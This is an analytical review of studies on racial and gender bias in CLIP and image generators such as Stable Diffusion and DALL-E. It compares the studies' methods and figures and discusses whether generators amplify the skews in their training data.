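*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's audit of its own model, tested how CLIP classified 10,000 photographs of faces using 21 possible labels. Fourteen labels combined race and gender, four were non-human, such as "gorilla", and three were related to crime, such as "thief". CLIP gave a non-human label to 14.4% of Black faces but to no more than 7.6% of any other group. It gave a crime label to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women.

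Girrbach and colleagues present their counts of crime words as confirming this audit, but the two studies agree about men and not about race. In the audit, CLIP gave crime labels most often to white faces (24.9%) and Indian faces (24.4%), followed by Middle Eastern faces (19.7%) and Black faces (16.4%). An experiment in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) may explain the figure for white faces. Given the label "a photo of a person" and labels that named a race or ethnicity, CLIP chose "person" for 47.9% of white people but for 5.0% or less of Black, Latino, Indian and East or Southeast Asian people. If white faces match racial labels poorly, CLIP is more likely to give them a label that doesn't mention race, such as "criminal". That wouldn't explain the high figure for Indian faces.

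Adding the label "child" reduced the share of 10- to 19-year-olds who received a crime-related or non-human label from 29.5% to 14.7%, although the pictures and the model were the same. A developer can also hide or reveal a model's associations by changing the minimum probability for keeping a label. When Agarwal and colleagues classified portraits of members of Congress and kept only labels with a probability above 4%, the top labels for both women and men included "lawmaker" and "legislator". When they lowered the threshold to 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

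### When an association predicts behaviour

Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, compared associations in embeddings with the text a model generates. They used 597 standardised portraits of people who had been recruited by psychologists in the United States and had stated their own race or ethnicity. In CLIP and two related models, SLIP and BLIP, portraits of white people were closer than portraits of Asian people to words such as "we" and "our", as opposed to "they" and "other", with effect sizes from 0.46 to 0.64. The other comparisons were less consistent. CLIP showed no difference between portraits of white and Black people, and SLIP placed portraits of Latino people closer than those of white people to "we".

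BLIP can also answer questions about a picture, so Wolfe and Caliskan asked it whether each person was American.

| Group | BLIP's association of white people with "we", compared with this group (d) | Share BLIP called American |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.51 | 3% |
| Latino | 0.65 | 61% |
| Black | 0.34 | 68% |
| White | – | 97% |

The association test correctly predicts that BLIP will call white people American more often than any other group, but not how large each gap will be. Based on the effect sizes, BLIP should have called Latino people American least often, but it called them American about 20 times as often as it did Asian people. An audit of the embeddings alone would therefore have missed the most serious problem. The two tests used different words and differently trained versions of BLIP, which may explain some of the mismatch.

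BLIP's captions mentioned race for up to 36% of Asian people and up to 18% of Black people, but never for white people. The association also affected generated images. When an image generator guided by CLIP started from each portrait with the prompt "an American person", it lightened the skin of people of every race, and the brightness of Black people's foreheads rose by 35%.

*Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) found a much closer match between embeddings and behaviour. In one experiment, the researchers measured how much closer each portrait was to 25 very positive words than to 25 very negative ones. They then had the model retrieve the 500 sentences closest to the portrait, each containing one word from a list of about 20,000, and averaged the pleasantness of those words. Across 114 analyses of this general kind, covering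 three models and six groups, the average correlation between the measured associations and the retrieval results was 0.83.

A high correlation is unsurprising here because both measurements use the same embeddings and the words come from the same list. Ghate and colleagues reply that the relationship isn't automatic, since its strength varied between groups. That is a fair point, but the study tests only systems that rank items by similarity. A photo search engine built directly on CLIP works this way, so an association test should predict its results well.

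Further training weakens the connection. Ghate and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cabello and colleagues, in which bias in a vision-language model's embeddings did not consistently match its bias after training for a specific task. They also cite work on language models in which reducing bias before such training did little to prevent discriminatory results afterwards. Marin-Llobet and colleagues similarly found that, for babysitters, the internal representations often leaned female while the models answered "male".

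Association tests are therefore most useful for image search and for classification with user-written labels. If a system has had further training or combines CLIP with a language model, its developers need to test its outputs.

The association of women with sexualised imagery also reaches the output. Steed and Caliskan's case study of images generated by iGPT found a tendency to sexualise women, although the evidence was qualitative. Wolfe and colleagues later studied nine CLIP models and found that web-trained models perpetuate the sexual objectification of women and girls. The pornography in LAION-400M is a likely source for models trained on that dataset, but iGPT learned from ImageNet, so explicit web-scraped captions can't be the only cause.

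### Whether more data makes stereotypes worse

Birhane and colleagues found that a larger training set made CLIP models more likely to classify people of colour as criminals, but only if the models were large. They gave the models the same 597 portraits and eight labels: "human being", four non-human labels and three related to crime. When the training set grew from 400 million to two billion pairs, the larger models' probability of labelling a man "criminal" rose by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. In the smaller models, it fell by 20% and 47%. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) announced the study without limiting the finding to larger models.

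These changes appear to be in percentage points. In one of the smaller designs, the share fell from 99.5% to 79.6% for Black men and from 98.1% to 51.0% for Latino men. Such high starting figures suggest that the test itself causes many of the answers, since only one of the eight labels is inoffensive. Although there were 14 model versions, only three designs had versions trained on each of the two datasets. Only one of those designs was large, so the evidence for the increase comes from a single design.

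Other results also depend on what researchers measure. Birhane and colleagues found that non-human labels became less likely with more data, even where "criminal" became more likely. The models in *DataComp* (2023), a project to build better web-scraped datasets, gave non-human labels to at most 0.1% of faces in any group, compared with 14.4% of Black faces in OpenAI's audit. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, by Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, compared 43 CLIP models and found that those trained on larger datasets tended to have more human-like biases in judging people by their faces. With more data, a model may learn to recognise people reliably as human but also learn more of the prejudices in how they are described.

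*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison, with 26 association tests on 131 CLIP models. Their training sets ranged from 12 million to five billion image-text pairs. The choice of dataset predicted the strength of the associations, but the number of pairs had no significant effect. This contradicts a 2022 study by Berg and colleagues, who compared nine CLIP models and found less gender bias in those with larger training sets. The newer study is more persuasive about size because it covers many more models and accounts for which family of datasets each one used. However, it doesn't rule out an effect of size, especially on particular stereotypes.

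Its measure of bias is also very broad. All 26 tests concern pleasantness, and at least eight compare flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons, so a model gets a higher bias score for learning that people prefer flowers to insects. This weakens the study's claim that datasets filtered to improve performance produce more biased models. The link between performance and association was strongest in the flower and instrument tests. For race, it was significant only when both the people and the attributes were shown as pictures. Better-performing models tended to associate women less strongly with pleasantness in two of the four combinations of images and text.

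The evidence favours examining a dataset's contents before its size. Adding more web pages can change the mix of people, captions and duplicates, and models trained on two datasets of the same size can learn different associations. Ghate and colleagues used Conceptual 12M as their reference because its makers had replaced people's names with the word "person". Models trained on most of the other datasets showed stronger associations than those trained on Conceptual 12M. Ghate and colleagues suggest that removing names may have helped, but they did not test this by training otherwise identical models with and without the names.

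## What image generators draw when the prompt leaves people unspecified

Images have no equivalent of a neutral word such as "person". If the prompt is just "a photo of a surgeon", the picture will suggest a gender, a skin tone and an age unless a mask and gown cover nearly everything.

Each image starts from different random noise, so one prompt can produce many different people, and a single picture of a male surgeon doesn't show that a model favors men. Researchers therefore generate a batch of images from the same prompt and count how many show, say, women. Larger batches give more precise estimates. If seven of ten images show women, the model's long-run share could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. If 70 of 100 do, the range narrows to between 60% and 79%.

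*Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) looked for where gender enters the process. It compared neutral prompts with versions that mention a man or a woman, first in the text embedding, then during the removal of noise, and finally in the finished image. The same trend appeared at all three stages, in three versions of Stable Diffusion that use two different text encoders. The paper concludes that the bias originates in the text embedding. The results fit that conclusion, but they don't rule out later steps adding to the disparity.

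### Traits, jobs and household objects

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion prompts that began "a photo of the face of" and generated 100 images for each. Ten of the prompts described a trait or an action. "An attractive person" produced faces close to a white ideal of beauty, "a thug" and "a poor person" produced dark-skinned faces, and "a terrorist" produced brown faces with dark hair and beards. "A person cleaning" produced only feminine-looking faces. No official statistics show what attractive people look like, so the researchers described these images instead of measuring them against a baseline. They argue that some of the prompts are harmful in themselves, because drawing "the face of a poor person" requires assuming that poverty shows in a face.

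For ten occupations, Bianchi and colleagues had a baseline in the US labour statistics for 2021. Every image of a housekeeper, nurse or flight attendant counted as female. Of the generated software developers, 99% counted as white, compared with 56% of real ones. Bianchi and colleagues call this stereotype amplification, but because the baseline is the workforce, it is stereotype exaggeration. The results for cooks and chefs don't fit even that description. A larger share of real cooks than of real chefs are white, yet most of the generated cooks were non-white and most of the generated chefs were white. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, and the images matched the prestige of the two jobs more closely than their actual racial makeup.

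The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. To label the images, the researchers took photographs of people who had stated their own gender and race, averaged CLIP's embeddings for each group, and gave each generated face the label of the nearest average. The only racial labels were white, Black and Asian, so a Latino-looking face had to get one of those three. CLIP also has its own racial associations, so some of the 99% may come from the labelling.

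Bianchi and colleagues also found a default in pictures of objects. They generated household items from prompts that named no place, then compared them with pictures from prompts that named North America, Asia or Africa. When the prompt named no place, 96% of kitchens, 99% of front doors and all of the backyards were closest to the North American versions.

Explicitly asking for something else often failed to fix such results. "A white poor person" still produced mostly darker-skinned faces, some of them with blue eyes. "An African man and his mansion" produced a simple or broken-down house, although Google Images could find a photograph that matched the request. Adding "from diverse cultures" diversified the images of software developers and flight attendants, but not those of terrorists. Bianchi and colleagues chose striking examples to draw attention to the problem, so their paper doesn't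 show how often counter-stereotype prompts fail.

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues also tested OpenAI's DALL-E, which had safeguards against stereotyping. Its images of occupations showed a range of skin tones and genders, but many of its other images resembled Stable Diffusion's. The policy brief on the study, *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), omits the occupation result and says that DALL-E performed similarly to Stable Diffusion.

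### Counting without identity labels

In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues wanted to measure diversity in images from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 without assigning a gender or ethnicity to each generated face. They generated 2,040 portraits of people "at work" from 68 prompts, which combined 17 options for ethnicity, one of which left it unspecified, with "man", "woman", "non-binary person" or just "person". They used a model that answers questions about images to turn each portrait into an embedding, and an algorithm to group the embeddings into 24 clusters of similar-looking portraits. Then they generated portraits for 146 occupations and assigned each one to a cluster.

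The researchers place each occupation portrait in a cluster of images whose prompts they know, instead of labelling it "white man". One cluster contained 40% of all the occupation portraits. The identity prompts for that cluster mostly mentioned a man or no gender, and most often described the person as Caucasian or white.

To compare the models with the workforce, Luccioni and colleagues sorted the occupations into five groups by their actual share of women workers. They then counted the images that fell into clusters where "woman" was one of the two most common gender terms.

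| Occupations | Women in workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second group | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle group | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth group | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Most women | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

The models mainly under-represent women, and the gap is widest in the middle of the table for both versions of Stable Diffusion. They do not exaggerate every stereotype, since that would put the last row above 86.8%. All three fall below that figure, DALL-E 2 by 30 points.

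In the same comparison for Black workers, their share varied less between jobs in the images than in the workforce. In the occupations with the most Black workers, where they made up 22.1% of the workforce, 16.8% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images fell in clusters associated with Black people. In those with the fewest, the figures were 4.7% of the workforce and 6.6% of the images. For DALL-E 2, the share of images stayed between 3.4% and 5.3% whatever the job.

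Clusters match groups only roughly, because some images of women will fall into mixed clusters that aren't counted. But a second method gave nearly the same percentages. Luccioni and colleagues used software to caption the portraits. Among the people whose gender the captions mentioned, women made up 38%, 33% and 20% for the three models, in the order of the table. The averages of the table's columns are 39%, 34% and 18%. Women make up 47% of the workforce.

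Luccioni and colleagues found DALL-E 2 the least diverse of the three models, which is hard to reconcile with the varied images that Bianchi and colleagues saw. Bianchi and colleagues judged a selection of pictures by eye. Luccioni and colleagues couldn't tell whether OpenAI was altering their prompts, so the two teams may not have tested the same system.

The people in generated images rarely match the workforce exactly. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) tested DALL-E 2 and the first Stable Diffusion on 43 occupations. Smith and colleagues report that only 8 of them came within 5% of the US workforce figures. Google's image results in 2013 matched the workforce far more often.

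### Four versions of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, tested whether later versions of a model are fairer. They wrote five neutral prompts for each of 20 occupations, such as "a headshot of a" followed by the job, and generated 20 images per prompt with each of four versions of Stable Diffusion, 8,000 in all. The program DeepFace labelled each person as a man or a woman. Men made up 76.4% of the images, although women make up almost exactly half of the workforce in these occupations when each is weighted equally.

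The table shows how far, in percentage points, women's share of the images fell below their share of the workforce. The last column can be calculated from the two before it because ten jobs count as male-typed and ten as female-typed.

| Version | Men in images | Shortfall of women, all jobs | Female-typed jobs | Male-typed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 | 41.1 | 13.1 |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 | 39.8 | 15.4 |
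| XL | 81.0% | 31.2 | 45.9 | 16.5 |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 | 26.0 | 14.8 |

The average shortfall was 20 to 31 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 20 to 46, but the 46 applies only to female-typed jobs in the XL version.

Even in the female-typed jobs, 57.6% of the images showed men. These models drew far fewer female librarians and hair stylists than there really are, whereas a model that exaggerated stereotypes would have drawn more. In one of the worst cases, women were 82% of actual social workers but 22% of the social workers in the images.

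A rough check of Gupta and Brown's figures suggests that women were under-represented to a similar degree in male-typed and female-typed jobs. In the male-typed jobs, women average about 20% of the workforce but made up about 5% of the images, so the number of women per man fell about fivefold, from 0.25 to 0.05. In the female-typed jobs, women average about 81% of the workforce but made up about 42% of the images, and the number of women per man fell about sixfold, from 4.2 to 0.7. Someone who studied only surgeons, pilots and engineers would have found the same shortage of women and could easily have mistaken this general under-representation for an exaggerated stereotype.

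The 57.6% depends partly on which jobs count as female-typed. The list includes "cleaner", although women make up 46% of cleaners in the workforce data that Gupta and Brown use. In the images, 80% to 92% of cleaners were men. Without cleaners, men's share would be about 54%. In version 3 Medium, men's share was 45.2%. That version's progress came entirely from female-typed jobs. In male-typed jobs, its shortfall of women was slightly larger than version 1.5's, and 98% of its pilots were men, up from 80–88% in the earlier versions.

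Other studies cast doubt on a male majority in jobs stereotyped as female. Gupta and Brown found that 40% of the nurses the XL version generated were men. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, generated 50 nurses with the same version, and all were women. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, generated ten nurses and ten teachers with a faster variant, and all were women. *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark of eight open models that include the XL version, found that all but the oldest were fairly balanced by sex but much weaker on racial diversity.

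Several features of the method could have inflated the number of men. DeepFace learned mostly from real photographs, and Gupta and Brown ran it with a setting that returns a label even when it finds no face. One of them checked 50 images and disagreed with two labels, which suggests a low error rate, though the sample was small. They also ran the XL version at half its usual width and height. Prompts that ask for a person at work may produce different people from prompts that ask for a face. The overall under-representation of women is well supported, since Luccioni and colleagues found it with different methods, but the size of the shortfall in female-typed jobs remains uncertain.

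DeepFace labelled 59.1% of the people as white and only 0.7% as Indian. The share labelled white rose from 56.7% in version 1.5 to 62.0% in 3 Medium. Gupta and Brown conclude that no version is diverse by any reasonable measure. But Metaxa and colleagues put people of colour at 22% of the US workforce, and by that baseline the images contain too few white people. Gupta and Brown did not compare the images with the racial make-up of each job, which they left for later work.

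All four Stable Diffusion versions came out between 2022 and 2024. The study's only newer system is OpenAI's GPT-image-1, which generated 100 images, 20 for each of five jobs. About 70% showed men, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion versions in the same jobs. The comparison favours GPT-image-1 because Gupta and Brown picked the five jobs in which the other models had been most stereotyped. With 20 images per job, the margin of error for a single job is about 20 percentage points either way.

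*Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) doesn't settle whether newer models are less stereotyped, because it has no figures on gender or race. The survey tested 103 models released from August 2022 to December 2024 on pictures of 100 random objects. It measured how often the pictures included things not in the prompt, such as a tree alongside a requested apple, how often models missed the prompt, and how unevenly extra objects appeared. By these measures, general-purpose models had become less biased, while those tuned for art and animation had become more so.

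### How much the wording matters

Gupta and Brown report that results depend on how the prompt is phrased, and increasingly so. For each job they calculated the standard deviation of men's share across the five phrasings, which averaged 9.6 points in version 1.5 and 13.3 in version 3 Medium. Much of this could be chance. The expected standard deviation from sampling alone is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the true share of men and n the number of images per phrasing. With 20 images, that comes to 11 points for a job with 50% men and 5 points for one with 95%. The formula also predicts their finding that female-typed jobs were more sensitive to phrasing, because men's shares in those jobs were closer to half. Gupta and Brown reused the same 20 noise patterns for every phrasing, which may have reduced the chance variation, but they didn't test how much of it remained.

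Better evidence comes from a program that searches for phrasings that skew the results. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, had a language model write prompts with instructions to avoid any mention of gender or race. As it wrote, their program scored each unfinished prompt by

log P(prompt) + λ log(average probability of the target group).

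The first term rewards prompts to which the language model assigns high probability. The second uses small classifiers to estimate, from the image generator's internal activity, how likely the picture is to show, say, a man. A larger λ gives this estimated skew more weight. The program keeps the few highest-scoring candidates, extends each by another word and scores them again.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompts from the language model alone produced 69% men and 27% women. With a large λ, prompts written to favour men raised men's share to 91%, and prompts written to favour women raised women's share to 66%. The search also worked on two versions that other researchers had altered to reduce bias, raising men's share from 59% to 76% in one of them. A model can therefore pass a bias test on standard job prompts and still have strong associations that appear with other wording.

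The words that shift the gender of the people drawn are often ordinary. Artists were 58% male by default and 79% male when the prompt described them as "focusing intently". Computers and saxophones were associated with men, while gardens and libraries were associated with women. A language model screened out prompts that gave the gender away, but some of those that remained were not neutral. One published example puts an engineer in a red dress, and another refers to a doctor's patient as "her patient". The search also looks for the worst cases, so its percentages don't describe what typical users get.

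The study also offers some support for Gupta and Brown. When the language model wrote longer prompts about nurses, roughly 40% of the images from version 1.5 showed men, close to the 35% that Gupta and Brown found. Extra detail in a prompt may weaken the association between a job and a gender.

### Stereotypes that a head count misses

When Bianchi and colleagues asked DALL-E for a disabled woman leading a meeting, it drew a visibly disabled woman listening to someone else. When they replaced "disabled" with "blonde", it drew the woman leading the meeting. The first picture would pass a test that only counted disabled women. Smith and colleagues describe a similar case from other research, in which the prompt "boy feeding woman" tended to produce pictures of a woman feeding a boy.

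Clothing and surroundings can also express a stereotype. When prompts differed only in nationality, Stable Diffusion drew an American man with a shiny new car and an Ethiopian or Iraqi man with a battered one. Luccioni and colleagues noticed many stereotypical headdresses in images of Native Americans. They found this pattern, which their clusters could not have shown, by browsing the images with tools they had built for the purpose.

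A picture can reflect a stereotype without containing a person. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested five generators: GPT Image-1, Google's Imagen 4, Flux 2 Pro, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion XL. The prompts asked for eight kinds of object, either designed for a named group, such as "car for women", or with no group named. Each prompt produced 20 images, for a total of 8,000. A vision-language model recorded eight attributes of each image, including colour and style. People checked 1,040 of these records and agreed with 92% of them.

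Cars for men were mostly sedans, while cars for women were compacts or hatchbacks. All 20 of Flux's laptops for women were rose gold, and all 20 of GPT Image-1's teddy bears for Black people were chocolate brown. Choi and colleagues accept that products for different groups may reasonably differ and that real preferences may be skewed, but they object to a model that gives everyone in a group the same thing.

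Choi and colleagues report uniform results in 26.6% of combinations of model, object and group, or 852 cases. But 852 is 26.6% of 3,200, which is the number of single attributes recorded across all the prompts, including those that named no group. Two of the eight attributes record whether the object or its background has any writing on it, so 20 images of toasters without writing would count as a uniform result. The figure therefore overstates how often a group received a stereotyped design. Imagen and Flux also responded to "cup for women" with menstrual cups. Choi and colleagues call this the most extreme bias they observed, but the prompt can be read as a request for a menstrual cup.

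The researchers also measured how closely the objects generated for each group resembled those generated when the prompt named no group. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), objects for middle-aged people (0.222) and white people (0.234) were the closest, and those for elderly people (0.302) and women (0.295) were the furthest. These gaps are small, and the order varied between models. Adding "avoiding stereotypical styles" to the prompt reduced the differences between groups by 31% in the three models tested. In GPT Image-1 and Qwen-Image, however, the designs within each group became more alike, though the change in uniformity was not statistically significant across the three models.

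### Newer commercial generators

Some commercial systems now skew towards women, even in jobs stereotyped as male. Hammad and Sowah generated 50 images for each of 30 roles with OpenAI's DALL-E 3, and women were the majority in 28 of them. Women made up 82% of the surgeons, 78% of the chief executives and 73% of the pilots, though the researchers put their real share of pilots at 5.8%.

The skew probably arises before the image model starts drawing. OpenAI's system rewrote every prompt, even when the researchers told it not to, and turned "A Doctor" into a long description of a South Asian woman in a clinic. Users see the combined result of the rewriting and the image model, and a company can change the rewriting at any time. Hammad and Sowah contrast their results with an earlier Australian study of the same product, in which only 29.7% of the images of medical students and pharmacists showed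 women. Their own tests date from 2024 and may not reflect OpenAI's current systems either.

The same study tested Emu, Meta's generator, through WhatsApp. It was more balanced than Stable Diffusion across the 30 roles, but 98% of the chief executives it drew were men. It also seemed to fill gaps in the prompt with information about the user. When the request for a politician came from a Pakistani phone number, 86% of the images contained a Pakistani flag, while a request from a Ghanaian number produced Ghanaian flags.

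Raza and colleagues tested five generators on five jobs, using ten images for each job, and had people label the images. These are the shares of women when the prompt mentioned no group.

| Generator | Chief executive | Nurse | Software engineer | Teacher | Athlete | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 70% | 30% | 60% | 70% | 90% | 64% |
| Imagen 4 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 40% | 58% |
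| FLUX.1 | 56% | 100% | 0% | 90% | 40% | 57% |
| Grok-2 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 40% |

Grok-2 and the Stable Diffusion variant only mildly underrepresented women on average, but the averages are misleading because both models drew every job as entirely male or entirely female. This is the kind of stereotype exaggeration Bianchi and colleagues described, and almost the opposite of what Gupta and Brown found. DALL-E 3 reversed several of the usual associations, including the one for nurses.

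It also drew mostly Asian people. In each job, they made up 60% to 100% of the images labelled Asian, Black or white. Imagen 4's chief executives and software engineers were all white, and its nurses were all Asian. These figures exclude images of people from other groups, such as Latinos.

Requests for diversity often failed in 2022 but now tend to overshoot. When Raza and colleagues added an instruction to be diverse, Grok-2's images of chief executives and software engineers went from all men to all women, and DALL-E 3's went from mostly women to all women. The share of women among Imagen 4's nurses fell from 100% to 40%, while DALL-E 3's stayed at about 30%. Each figure is based on ten images, so a change of 20 or 30 points may be chance, but a switch from no women to all women is too large to be chance.

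## Whether image generators amplify their training data

A generator that draws too few female engineers may have copied the shortage from its training images or made it worse. To find out which, researchers have to compare its outputs with those images rather than with the workforce. Stable Diffusion is the main test case because its training images came from LAION, whose contents researchers can search.

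The argument that image generators amplify their training data depends on a weak assumption, that the training images for a job are examples of what the prompt asks for. The evidence is that women make up a smaller share of the images generated for a job than of the training images for the same job. Since the model learned what the job looks like from those training images, the argument goes, it must have intensified the skew.

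In *Fair Diffusion*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) used CLIP to find 1.8 million LAION images that resembled the text "a photo of the face of a" followed by one of about 150 jobs. They gave the same text to Stable Diffusion 1.5, generated 250 images per job and had software label gender in both sets. For 56% of the jobs, the generated images were further from an even gender split than the training images, and for 22% they were closer. For the other 22%, the gender shares in the two sets were within four percentage points of each other.

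With 250 images per job, the margin of error is up to six points, so chance probably put some jobs in the wrong group. Friedrich and colleagues concluded that the outputs were more biased on average, but they saw no clear tendency across individual jobs. Teachers were almost evenly split in LAION and skewed in the outputs, while designers were less skewed in the outputs than in LAION. CLIP selected the training images, so the baseline may already reflect CLIP's associations with each job.

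Seshadri and colleagues selected training images by their captions instead. For each of 62 jobs, they sampled 500 LAION images whose captions named the job. They then generated 500 images with each of four short prompts, such as "a photo of the face of an engineer". Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers and 10% of the generated ones. Their formula compares how far each share is from 50%, which here gives

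|10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 40 − 25 = 15 points.

The average over all jobs and prompts was 12.57 points for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### Captions mention the exception

About 60% of the captions in the sample mentioned the person's gender, whereas the test prompts never do. Captions mentioned gender more often when it was unexpected for the job. Among training images of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women mentioned gender, compared with 30% of those for men. Across jobs, captions tended to mention women's gender more often where women were rarer (a correlation of −0.46).

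Suppose 20 of 100 training images of mechanics show women. At the rates above, captions would omit gender for about 6 of the women and 56 of the men, so women would be about 10% of the people captioned simply as mechanics. A model that perfectly reproduced the images with those captions would draw women about 10% of the time when asked for "a mechanic", and the formula would give about ten points of amplification.

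The results for engineers fit this pattern closely. Women appeared in 40% of the training images of engineers whose captions mentioned gender and in 10% of the rest. They also appeared in 10% of the generated images. The model therefore did not amplify the skew relative to training images whose captions, like the prompt, left gender out.

Captions and prompts differ in other ways too. LAION captions containing "president" refer to the heads of companies, sports teams and local associations, but Stable Diffusion usually generates a national leader, often an American one, from the prompt "a photo of the face of a president". Training captions also describe clothes, places and activities that hint at gender. To reduce these differences, Seshadri and colleagues used a separate language model's embeddings to choose the 500 captions for each job that were most similar to the prompt. The table gives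 the average amplification in percentage points for each way of choosing the captions.

| Training captions used | Version 1.4, all prompts | Version 1.5, all prompts | Version 1.4, "photo of the face" | Version 1.4, "portrait photo" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any that name the job | 12.57 | 12.07 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| No mention of gender | 8.66 | 7.97 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
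| Most similar, no mention of gender | 4.35 | 3.59 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

About two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappears. The rest depends heavily on the prompt. The 1.11 points for "photo of the face" could be chance, unlike the 8.72 points for "portrait photo."

In a final experiment, Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions themselves as prompts, and average amplification fell to 0.68 points. This average understates what the model adds, because most of the captions stated the person's gender, and the generated image matched a stated gender 98% of the time. For captions that didn't mention gender, amplification was 2.05 points, which is a better estimate of the model's effect. Both figures are small but statistically distinguishable from zero.

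### Two readings of the same numbers

On one reading, Stable Diffusion mostly mirrors its training data. It was trained to produce images that fit their captions, so the fair comparison is between its images for a prompt and the training images whose captions resemble that prompt. By that standard, the model adds at most a few percentage points of bias for many prompts, and the rest of the apparent amplification comes from how people write captions. A developer who accepted this reading would work on the captions, which Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting to look more like the prompts people type.

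Amplification can also be judged by the pictures users get. People type short prompts, and Seshadri and colleagues accept that hardly anyone would use a training caption word for word. A quarter of the engineers in the training images were women, but someone who asks for an engineer gets a woman one time in ten. Although the mismatch between captions and prompts explains this drop, the user still gets the more skewed pictures. Developers also choose which captions to train on, so they are partly responsible for the mismatch.

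The readings differ on which images count as the training data for "engineer". The first explains what the model learned more convincingly, because an image captioned "female engineer" is not an example of what goes with a caption that doesn't mention gender. That reading doesn't make the skew harmless, and it doesn't explain all of the amplification, since the "portrait photo" prompt still produced nearly nine points.

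The amplification figure for a job also varies with the prompt, even though the training images stay the same. Seshadri and colleagues found that "a portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "a photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. The artists that Plitsis and colleagues generated were mostly men by default, but 84% were female when the prompt called them "ethereally beautiful".

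The averages in each row of the table may also cover slightly different sets of jobs, because Seshadri and colleagues left out jobs whose lean reversed, and a job's training share depends on which captions they used. They also couldn't isolate the effect of the text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 use CLIP's encoder, which OpenAI had trained on unpublished data and which stayed unchanged while the rest of the model was trained on LAION. Some of the remaining skew may come from the encoder.

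CLIP also labelled people's gender. It is more than 95% accurate on a standard set of face photographs, but it may make more mistakes on messy web pictures than on clean generated portraits. Those extra mistakes would make the training images look more balanced than they are, and the amplification look larger than it is.

### How guidance strengthens a skew

Some amplification can also arise while the model is generating an image. Most current generators use a technique called classifier-free guidance, which makes pictures fit the prompt more closely. At each step of removing noise, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty prompt. The program then exaggerates the difference between them:

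prediction = empty + w × (prompted − empty).

The number w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the empty prompt cancels out and guidance is off. Higher values give pictures that match the prompt better but vary less. Users can often change w, which commonly defaults to 7.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the idealised effect. Guidance favours each picture in proportion to

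P(picture) × P(prompt | picture)^w.

The exponent strengthens a skew. Suppose that without guidance, 25% of the engineers a model draws are women, and half the people it draws from an empty prompt are women. A picture of a man is then three times as likely as a picture of a woman to go with the word "engineer". At w = 2 that ratio becomes nine to one, and women's share of the engineers falls to 10%. At w = 3 it becomes 27 to one, and their share falls below 4%. Real models shift much less, because the formula describes each noisy step only approximately and doesn't carry over exactly to the finished pictures.

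Guidance turns a moderate tendency into nearly uniform results, much as a recognition model does when it chooses the most likely label. This may help explain why using captions as prompts produced so little amplification. When a researcher repeats one short prompt 500 times, guidance pushes every image in the same direction. With hundreds of different captions, it would push some images towards women and others towards men, and the effects could largely cancel out.

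### Generators with guidance switched off

If guidance causes much of the amplification, a model without it should stay close to its training data. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an artificial dataset of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The digits stood in for jobs and the colours for gender, and the share of red ranged from 20% for one digit to 80% for another. With guidance off, the generated shares were about two percentage points from the training shares. The gap widened as guidance increased, with about two-thirds of the increase in the gap occurring between the two lowest settings.

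Kim and colleagues also guided one model with a separate classifier, an older technique. When they trained the classifier on digits with the colour pattern reversed, guidance pushed the same model's colours the opposite way. This is good evidence that guidance can set the direction of amplification as well as its size, at least for coloured digits.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, studied generators that take no prompt. They trained the generators on photographs of celebrities and of clothes, without captions, labels or guidance, then generated 10,000 images at a time. They used the same classifier to label the generated images and a set of real images left out of training, so that the classifier's errors would affect both sets similarly.

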